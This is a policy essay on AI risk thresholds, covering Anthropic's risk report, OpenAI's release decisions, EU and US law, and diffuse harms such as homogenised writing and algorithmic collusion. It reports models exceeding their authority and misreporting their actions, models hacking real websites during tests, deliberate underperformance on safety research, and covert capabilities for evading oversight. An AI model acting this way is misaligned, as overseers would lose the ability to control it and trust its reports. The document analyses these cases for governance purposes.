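Ordinary readings of these words can differ a hundredfold in the risk they allow. In the middle row, suppose that "very unlikely" means 5 per cent, that safeguards would prevent 60 per cent of the harm, and that the rest would be a full catastrophe. The risk is then equivalent to a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, which equals Aaronson's Faust parameter. If "very unlikely" means 0.1 per cent and safeguards would prevent 80 per cent of the harm, the risk is equivalent to a 1 in 5,000 chance.

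Most of the table also depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get around the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. Staff finding no plot is good evidence that there is none only if the models cannot hide what they are doing. Anthropic accepts that if they can, several other claims would fail as well. The factors in the formula are therefore less independent than they look.

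Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agrees that strong covert capabilities are probably absent for now, but he found the other arguments weaker than he had expected and became slightly less confident that the risk was low. He particularly objects to Claim 6, arguing that if a model were misaligned in many situations and nobody had noticed, the company's understanding of it would be badly wrong, and it would be strange to rely on the same company to prevent the harm. He also rejects the step from eight known routes to all routes, because preparing for eight dangers shows only that a developer can handle the dangers it thought of.

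One of the eight routes Anthropic considers is a kind of diffuse harm, in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across a great deal of safety research. No single task would look like sabotage, but the total could leave later models less safe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that such underperformance is inherently hard to detect. Anthropic therefore recognises that many small failures can add up to a catastrophe, though it looks for them in its own laboratories. The report covers only misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, so it excludes effects such as mass unemployment or widespread misinformation.

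### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. In a later system card, the document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The company still thought its arguments probably supported "very low". Mowshowitz thinks "very low" is wrong by the report's own logic, since Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberate misalignment as low and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He leans towards "medium", but admits that nobody has strictly defined these labels.

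In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because its summary called the alignment risk "low" while the body called it "very low". By August, "low" was Anthropic's official view. If a nuclear operator confused 1 in 10,000 with 1 in a million, a regulator would know that the estimate was off by a factor of 100. With labels alone, nobody can tell how serious such a mistake is.

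Anthropic also judged the risk from automated research to be "low", but with less confidence than before. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company explained that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Mowshowitz describes a newer test made from problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8 per cent of them, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

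Outside reviewers have been more sceptical of Anthropic's reasoning than of its conclusion. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the February report's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was more favourable about the August version, for which Anthropic gave it extensive private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

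That disagreement matters because Anthropic has attached several duties to this threshold. Once a model crosses it, the company must get an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions, and its promises to delay in certain competitive situations can apply. Anthropic redefined the threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but progress slows for other reasons, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This may be sensible, since the company wants to detect runaway acceleration. But Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold if its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and he thinks companies should honour their thresholds even when that seems pointless.

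The reviews have also varied in independence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It did not veto or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's policy is stricter about the reviews it requires, which reviewers must be free to publish except for confidential details.

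### What went wrong

Anthropic disclosed several failures that bear on whether its argument can be trusted. The worst involved its bioweapon filters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. Outside vendors had vetted the approximately 50,000 people with access, often poorly. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

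The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging, so Anthropic had to search the original transcripts. An AI model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the model's defences. There may therefore have been no harm. But in February, while the filters were still off, Anthropic had rated the risk in this area as very low, and it has since raised the February rating to low.

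The February rating was wrong because one of its premises was false, and Anthropic took eleven months to find the mistake. Mistakes of this kind can easily add more risk than an assessment calculates. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million if all of an assessment's premises hold, but there is a 1 per cent chance that a premise is false and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, of which 10 in a million comes from the possible false premise. A developer that wants to claim a very low risk therefore has to show that such mistakes are rare.

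Some of the other lapses weaken particular claims. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic reported exposing models' written reasoning to grading during training, training a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and running unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources and no monitoring. Grading the reasoning weakens Claim 1 because it can teach a model to write whatever scores well, and Anthropic relies on that reasoning to judge whether a model is hiding anything. In another case, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

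Mowshowitz was still somewhat reassured, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to publish them. His reaction seems fair, because no other leading developer explains its decisions in as much detail, according to Williams and Freund, and a company that discloses nothing gives outsiders no reason to think it has made fewer errors.

Anthropic's treatment of benefits is harder to assess. Its policy requires a judgment that the benefits justify the risks, and the report discusses the benefits of Anthropic being a leading AI company. Benefits of that kind, such as influence over regulation or better safety research, count in favour of nearly everything the company does, so they cannot show whether a particular release is worth its risk.

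### What the companies actually did

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. This was a clear application of its framework, which listed cyberattacks and required stronger safeguards at the critical level.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it exceeded its authority and misreported its actions more often than its predecessor had. These faults are not capabilities, and they fell outside the three areas that the April 2025 framework tracked. OpenAI was in effect applying GAMAB, the European transport rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the old one. Under the framework's main test, a model that behaved worse than its predecessor could still have passed if its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of mass casualties.

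The decision was probably good. The unwritten rule has an advantage over the written one because it stops small declines from adding up. But a company that follows a rule only by choice can stop following it without telling anyone.

Anthropic released its strongest public model in November under two names. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with fewer restrictions, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it. The company had split Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same way. This approach is practical because it restricts access to dangerous knowledge while still supporting research.

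The policy's categories cover the biological half of this arrangement but not the cyber half. Williams and Freund note that earlier versions kept cyber operations under assessment and that version 3.0 removed them, perhaps because Anthropic thought they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd. Yet cyber abilities now help determine which customers get which product, and incidents in cyber tests raised the official rating for misalignment. These decisions suggest that the company's idea of unacceptable risk is broader in practice than in its written policy.

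Anthropic also decided not to release Model 2, for reasons outside its policy. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. In November 2026 it went further and paused general releases. Its policy requires a delay only in the two competitive situations. People outside the company benefit from such caution but cannot rely on it. Maheshwari and Nyholm make the same complaint about risks imposed at someone else's discretion.

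In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published on 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies had systems that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

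An account from unnamed employees cannot show how many share their view or how good their evidence is. It also does not contradict the August verdict, because that verdict covered only the models of mid-July. But these employees have seen test results that outsiders have not, and they worry about control, which OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not track as a separate danger.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would satisfy any test that applies only to release, and it would protect the public from misuse by customers. It would protect much less against a model that its developer cannot control, which could still sabotage research, attack outside computers or escape, and fewer people would know it existed. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

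## How much risk does the law allow?

Few of the laws that apply to general-purpose AI in 2026 set a limit on risk. Most require the developer to choose a limit, write it down and keep to it. The developer cannot rewrite these laws when they become inconvenient, as it can its own safety framework.

### High-risk uses in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to a general test of acceptable risk. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk AI system must reduce its dangers until the residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, is "judged to be acceptable". The procedure is much the same as Guide 51's, except that the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination.

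The Act classifies a system as high-risk according to its use. It lists uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and it also covers AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. A chatbot isn't high-risk merely because somebody could ask it to rank job applicants. If an employer adapts one for that purpose, the employer generally takes on the provider's duties. There is then a fixed use for the risk assessment under Article 9, but the employer has to judge the risks of a model it did not build.

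The phrase "judged to be acceptable" does not specify who judges. For most of the listed uses, the provider makes that judgment and certifies its own system, usually with the help of technical standards.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, criticised the European Commission's draft, then still under negotiation, for requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". They thought this was unworkable because a developer can always add one more safeguard. The Commission had already tried a similar rule for medical devices, which left no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. In practice, following the "state of the art" counted as having done everything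 possible. Although the rule sounded absolute, the acceptable level of risk came to depend on industry practice and standards committees, which have little experience of human rights.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness from negligence law. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and how much less useful it would make the product. For example, a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. A system may still fail the test when its risks are as low as anyone can make them, if it is too dangerous for the good it does. They suggested ALARP, the rule that British nuclear operators follow, as a compromise because it takes account of cost but favours caution.

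Their best objection to their own proposal is that a company weighing costs against other people's rights will tend to favour itself. They therefore wanted regulators to guide these judgments and affected groups to have a say in them.

The final Act adopts part of this. Providers must reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, and Article 9 covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or by informing users. But legislators left out proposals that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable and that outside stakeholders be involved where relevant. Technical feasibility still has no obvious stopping point, so the criticism of the draft applies to much of the final text.

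Companies have more time to work out what the high-risk rules mean. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### General-purpose models in Europe

The AI Act has separate rules for the models underneath these systems. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have had further duties. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), such a risk must come from the abilities of the most capable models, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread at scale. It includes harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

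Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act doesn't specify how much systemic risk may remain. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks each developer to set that limit itself.

A developer that signs the Code must define risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on the model's capabilities, so most are capability thresholds. The developer must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. For example, if a developer would consider a model too dangerous once it completed 80 per cent of the steps in making a pathogen, the developer might set the limit at 60 per cent.

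These criteria are binding once the developer has chosen them. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, then add safeguards and assess it again. The Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it doesn't specify which combinations are unacceptable.

The Commission's AI Office can check the result. Developers must send the office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, according to Kyrychenko and colleagues. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the market. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it must show another way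 that it complies with the Act.

This is stricter than leaving companies alone, because an official can ask why a tier is so high. But the official has no number to compare the tier with. One developer could adopt a limit a hundred times higher than another's, and both could give a plausible justification.

### The ban that American states dropped

California nearly adopted a more direct rule. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a very expensive AI model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

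The word "unreasonable" would have left courts to decide how much risk was acceptable. A judge could have applied something like the Hand formula. If a model had a 1-in-10,000 chance of enabling $500 million of damage, the expected loss would be $50,000, so the developer would have had to take any effective precaution that cost less. The bill would also have let courts compare a developer's safety plan with those of its rivals, making industry practice part of the legal standard, as the "state of the art" did for European medical devices.

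Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. In effect, he wanted something closer to Article 9. That approach would suit a model that screens job applicants, but a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous whatever its intended use.

New York's legislature revived the ban in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model, one of the most advanced, if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This time critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from certain crimes that a model committed without meaningful human involvement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December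 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewritten version dropped the ban.

### What the state laws require instead

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose such a risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, these developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk.

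The final RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

None of these laws bans the release of a model for being too dangerous. A developer that published a threshold of a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and stayed below it, could comply with SB 53. It would face terrible publicity, and people it injured could still sue under product liability law, but a state official could not use SB 53 to force a lower threshold.

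The laws do make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. Critics could only object when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but if a developer breaks a commitment that is still in its published framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

### What fifty deaths would trigger

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

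These figures set only the severity of the harm, so they are not a complete risk threshold. How probable the harm must be depends on the word "material", which the law does not define. A 1 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people means 100 expected deaths, and most people would call that material. It is less clear whether a court would say the same of a 1-in-100,000 chance, which a nuclear regulator would consider far too high for a disaster of that size.

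The figure of 50 people determines which possible accidents are serious enough for the framework to cover, not how many deaths the law permits. A developer can still sell a model that could kill 5,000 people if it has truthfully described the risk and its safeguards and followed its own rules.

The law's definition of catastrophe excludes almost all diffuse harm, however many people it affects, partly because of the "single incident" condition. If 51 people killed themselves over a year after a chatbot encouraged them to, their deaths would not count together, because each would be a separate incident. The deaths would also fall outside the listed causes.

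### Federal control without a published limit

The US government can block a model without any of these tests. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers then had strong reason to follow the government's view, even though the framework was voluntary.

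Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. Officials can apply them quickly in an emergency, but the controls contain no general standard for how much danger a product may pose to the public. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, so neither developers nor the people exposed to the risk could know what the government had allowed or what would lead to a withdrawal.

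The administration has also sought promises from the companies. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mentions President Trump's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a "morally binding" agreement that relies largely on companies policing themselves.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have given the government a formal but narrow power to block models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

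Anthropic took the figures from California's SB 53, where setting a figure too high lets a company leave some dangers out of a document. In the draft, a figure that is too high would instead prevent the government from using this power to stop a model that might kill 40 people.

The word "imminent" may be the greater obstacle. Testers might discover that a model could guide a small group through making a dangerous virus, but that the work would take 18 months. The risk would be foreseeable and possibly enormous, yet a judge could reasonably doubt that it was imminent. Blocking the model would achieve nothing by the time the group was ready to release the virus.

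The Commerce Department could not issue the order itself but would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, D.C., to issue it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available. The department would presumably tell the judge about that harm, since it would be the reason for the case. Still, a law that lists only the harms of blocking a model encourages a court to give them extra weight.

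The evaluators under Anthropic's bill could be weak too. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators could certify their own competence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require evaluators to meet standards. Its duties, which include audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53, but Hashim thinks Anthropic's would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

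Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. His concern is understandable, since Anthropic had just lost two products for nearly three weeks. He compared the proposed procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. He also said the bill would leave companies liable for harm and would not replace export controls, and he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

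Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. Even in workplaces, an official can obtain a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first, with a quick challenge in court afterwards. This order seems better if the possible harm is irreversible, because a developer whose model is wrongly blocked loses some weeks of sales and can recover. But it requires a court that acts quickly, or a government could ruin a company it disliked by blocking one model after another.

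### Amodei's November proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing in June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. At the end of November, he went well beyond his company's draft bill in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

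This is a fair objection to taking the risk as given and asking only whether the benefits are worth it. But a limit is still needed, since somebody has to decide when a risk is small enough.

Under the proposals described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", following a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

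That power would also cover training and internal use, so it would apply even to a model that its developer had decided never to sell. The test omits the draft bill's figures and its imminence requirement. "Unacceptable" is broader but as vague as the EU's "acceptable", so the protection would depend on who ran the process and what evidence they required.

Amodei's other two proposals limit speed. One would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future models. The other is legislation to moderate how fast abilities advance across the industry. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. A waiting period is easier to enforce than a risk threshold because no one has to estimate the probability of catastrophe. However, it doesn't specify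 what people must do if they find a danger during that time.

He still opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and the benefits are too great. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", or rules that an industry shapes for its own advantage. Large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones, but a power to stop frontier training would first affect the few companies at the frontier, including Anthropic.

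### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity.

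The law gives a court unusually wide discretion. Under one test that California judges have used, a practice is unfair if the gravity of its harm outweighs its usefulness. A judge who applied this test here would in effect have to do a cost-benefit analysis of frontier AI, including a chance of extinction that may or may not be small. The results of Jones's and Bostrom's economic models differ too widely to help the judge much.

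The plaintiffs may not get that far. Private plaintiffs under this law must normally show that the unfair practice has already cost them money or property, and most of the danger they describe lies in the future. The companies can also argue that legislators should make a decision of this size. Even so, the chief executives' public warnings make it hard for their companies to dismiss the risk as fanciful.

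### Who sets the level of risk

| Rule or proposal | Test | Who decides how much risk is too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Residual risk is "judged to be acceptable" | Usually the provider, under the eye of regulators |
| AI Act and Code of Practice, general-purpose models | The developer's own tiers, with a safety margin | The developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) and the 2025 RAISE Act | No "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | A court |
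| SB 53, the final RAISE Act and SB 315 | The developer follows its published framework | The developer |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | None published | The Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | Congress sets the severity, and a court decides the rest |
| Amodei's proposals | No "unacceptable risk to the public" | A government agency |
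| Public Citizen's lawsuit | No unfair business practice | A court |

Legislators have specified how many deaths make a catastrophe, but not what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. This is partly sensible, because nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well, and a number in a statute is slow to correct. It also lets legislators avoid voting to accept a specific chance that their constituents will die.

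Courts are poorly placed to set the numerical risk limit that the law lacks. A judge rules on one model at a time, so 35 separate rulings could each allow a modest risk without anyone considering the total. A regulator could set a limit for the whole industry and revise it as the evidence improved, which is roughly how nuclear safety regulation works. Amodei's outline leaves room for this, but Anthropic's October draft did not, because, as Hashim points out, it would never have allowed the Commerce Department to set a standard for what counts as a safe model.

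## Which AI harms come from no single use?

A harm that is rare in any one conversation can still happen every day. If one conversation in ten million ends in serious harm and people hold a billion conversations a day, about 100 people are seriously harmed each day, or 36,500 a year.

Harm of this kind is large in total, but each injury came from one conversation, which somebody can find in the records and read. If that conversation had gone differently, the person would probably not have been hurt. Engineers can look for the fault, and the family can sue, as the parents in the ChatGPT suicide cases did.

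A harm is diffuse if removing any one use would barely change it. Some harms fall between diffuse harms and those traceable to a single use, because their victims are real but impossible to identify. If flattering chatbots raised the yearly rate of psychosis among 100 million users from 30 to 31 per 100,000, they would cause 1,000 extra cases a year. But 30,000 users would have fallen ill anyway, and no doctor could tell which patients were the extra ones.

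Diffuse harm can arise because tiny effects add up, many organisations rely on the same model, AI agents affect one another, or widespread use changes institutions and how much they need people. The evidence is much better for some of these causes than for others.

### Small effects that add up

The best evidence concerns sameness in writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, recruited 293 people online to write eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8 per cent and for usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story was) by 9 per cent, and the least creative writers gained the most.

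But the stories from writers with access to AI were also more alike. When writers could get one idea from the AI, a story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by about a tenth of the range found among unaided stories. This loss of variety is visible only across the group of stories. Doshi and Hauser compare it to a social dilemma, in which each person gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off.

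Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI did somewhat better on creative tasks than people without it (by 0.27 standard deviations), but their ideas were much less diverse (by 0.86 standard deviations). The diversity figure is less certain because fewer of the studies measured it.

People may lean on AI less when they have a reason to stand out. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran one trial with 200 story writers and another with 400 people writing pitches for a camera. They offered some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. Among those using AI, the originality bonus made the pitches more varied. The stories were also more varied, but that difference could have been due to chance. Even with the originality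 bonus, people using AI produced less varied writing than people working alone. Participants with more experience of AI relied on it more heavily, so practice may not reduce this loss of variety.

AI help may also push opinions in one direction. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of AI was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that took neither side. But the participants chose how much to use it, and people without a strong opinion may be the most likely to let a chatbot write for them.

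A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids that difficulty. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, and asked models from three companies to revise them. The students' revisions had been small and had moved the essays in different directions. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in the same direction, whichever company had made the model. This happened even when the researchers asked for only minimal edits.

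It is harder to show that whole communities are becoming more alike. Researchers usually convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how similar the lists are. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that the result can depend mostly on how long the texts are. An earlier study by Liu had suggested that conservatives' comments on Reddit grew more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' comments changed far less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81 per cent of the difference between the two groups remained.

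They found the same error in 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Answers on two large technical sites had only grown longer after ChatGPT's release, which made them seem more alike. Doshi and Hauser's result was more robust and held with three kinds of embedding. AI help therefore makes people's writing more alike in experiments, but there is no reliable sign of the same effect in these two online communities.

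A similar pattern appears in science, though the evidence about causes is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations, while research as a whole concentrates on a narrower range of topics. The study can't fully establish that AI is the cause, because ambitious scientists may adopt new tools first.

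### One model in many places

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a fifth of their qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use the same model and it scores that person the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 5. No employer has become less accurate, but a fifth of qualified applicants now can't get a job at any of them.

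This is the main worry about algorithmic monoculture, the reliance of many decision-makers on one system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) identifies another harm, using a mathematical model of two firms hiring from the same pool. Sharing an algorithm can leave the firms with worse recruits overall, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own judgment. The second firm to choose takes the next name on the same ranking, so it is exposed to the same errors as the first. If the firms judged candidates separately, the second choice would draw on an independent assessment.

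Buying models from different companies only partly protects against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

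This is good evidence that models share errors, but it doesn't show that those errors are already keeping people out of work. Employers want different things, and many still interview candidates. Human recruiters also share prejudices, so the fair baseline for models is the correlated mistakes recruiters already make, rather than ten independent judges.

Monoculture can also change the standards an institution applies. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026. An earlier analysis had attributed 21 per cent of them to AI. Those reviews put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance and more on whether others could reproduce the work or scale it up. Their scores averaged a point higher. Reviewers who delegate the job to AI may differ from those who don't, so AI may not account for all of the gap. Still, if each paper had four reviews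 and the AI-written ones fell at random, about 60 per cent of papers would get at least one. An author has little reason to complain about a single generous review, but the conference may end up selecting for different qualities without anyone having decided that it should.

### Agents that affect one another

A group of AI agents can behave badly even if each member passes its own tests. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 to 200 agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents picked a name from a list and scored points if they matched. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a shared name. Some names won far more often than others, even where agents tested alone had shown no preference. This bias arose from repeated interactions between agents, so testing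 one agent alone would have missed it.

Pricing is an example with an obvious victim, the buyer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Nobody told the models to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

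In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, inferring from price patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. Removing the software from either station would presumably have lowered margins, so this harm isn't spread over millions of uses. But neither station's software was harmful without the other's, so an inspector who examined each product separately could have approved both.

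The petrol software was much simpler than a general-purpose model, and the other two studies used artificial games. All three studies show that interaction can produce harm nobody intended, but they give little evidence of how often this will happen as people use agents to shop, negotiate and trade.

### Are young people losing jobs?

Studies disagree about whether AI is reducing work for young people. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In France, *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

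Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests an economy-wide cause.

The findings can be partly reconciled. Hiring can fall while headcount stays level if fewer people leave, and a drop in hiring mostly hurts people looking for a first job. The countries' labour markets also differ. The American gap is large enough to take seriously, but the Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every decline that began around ChatGPT's release.

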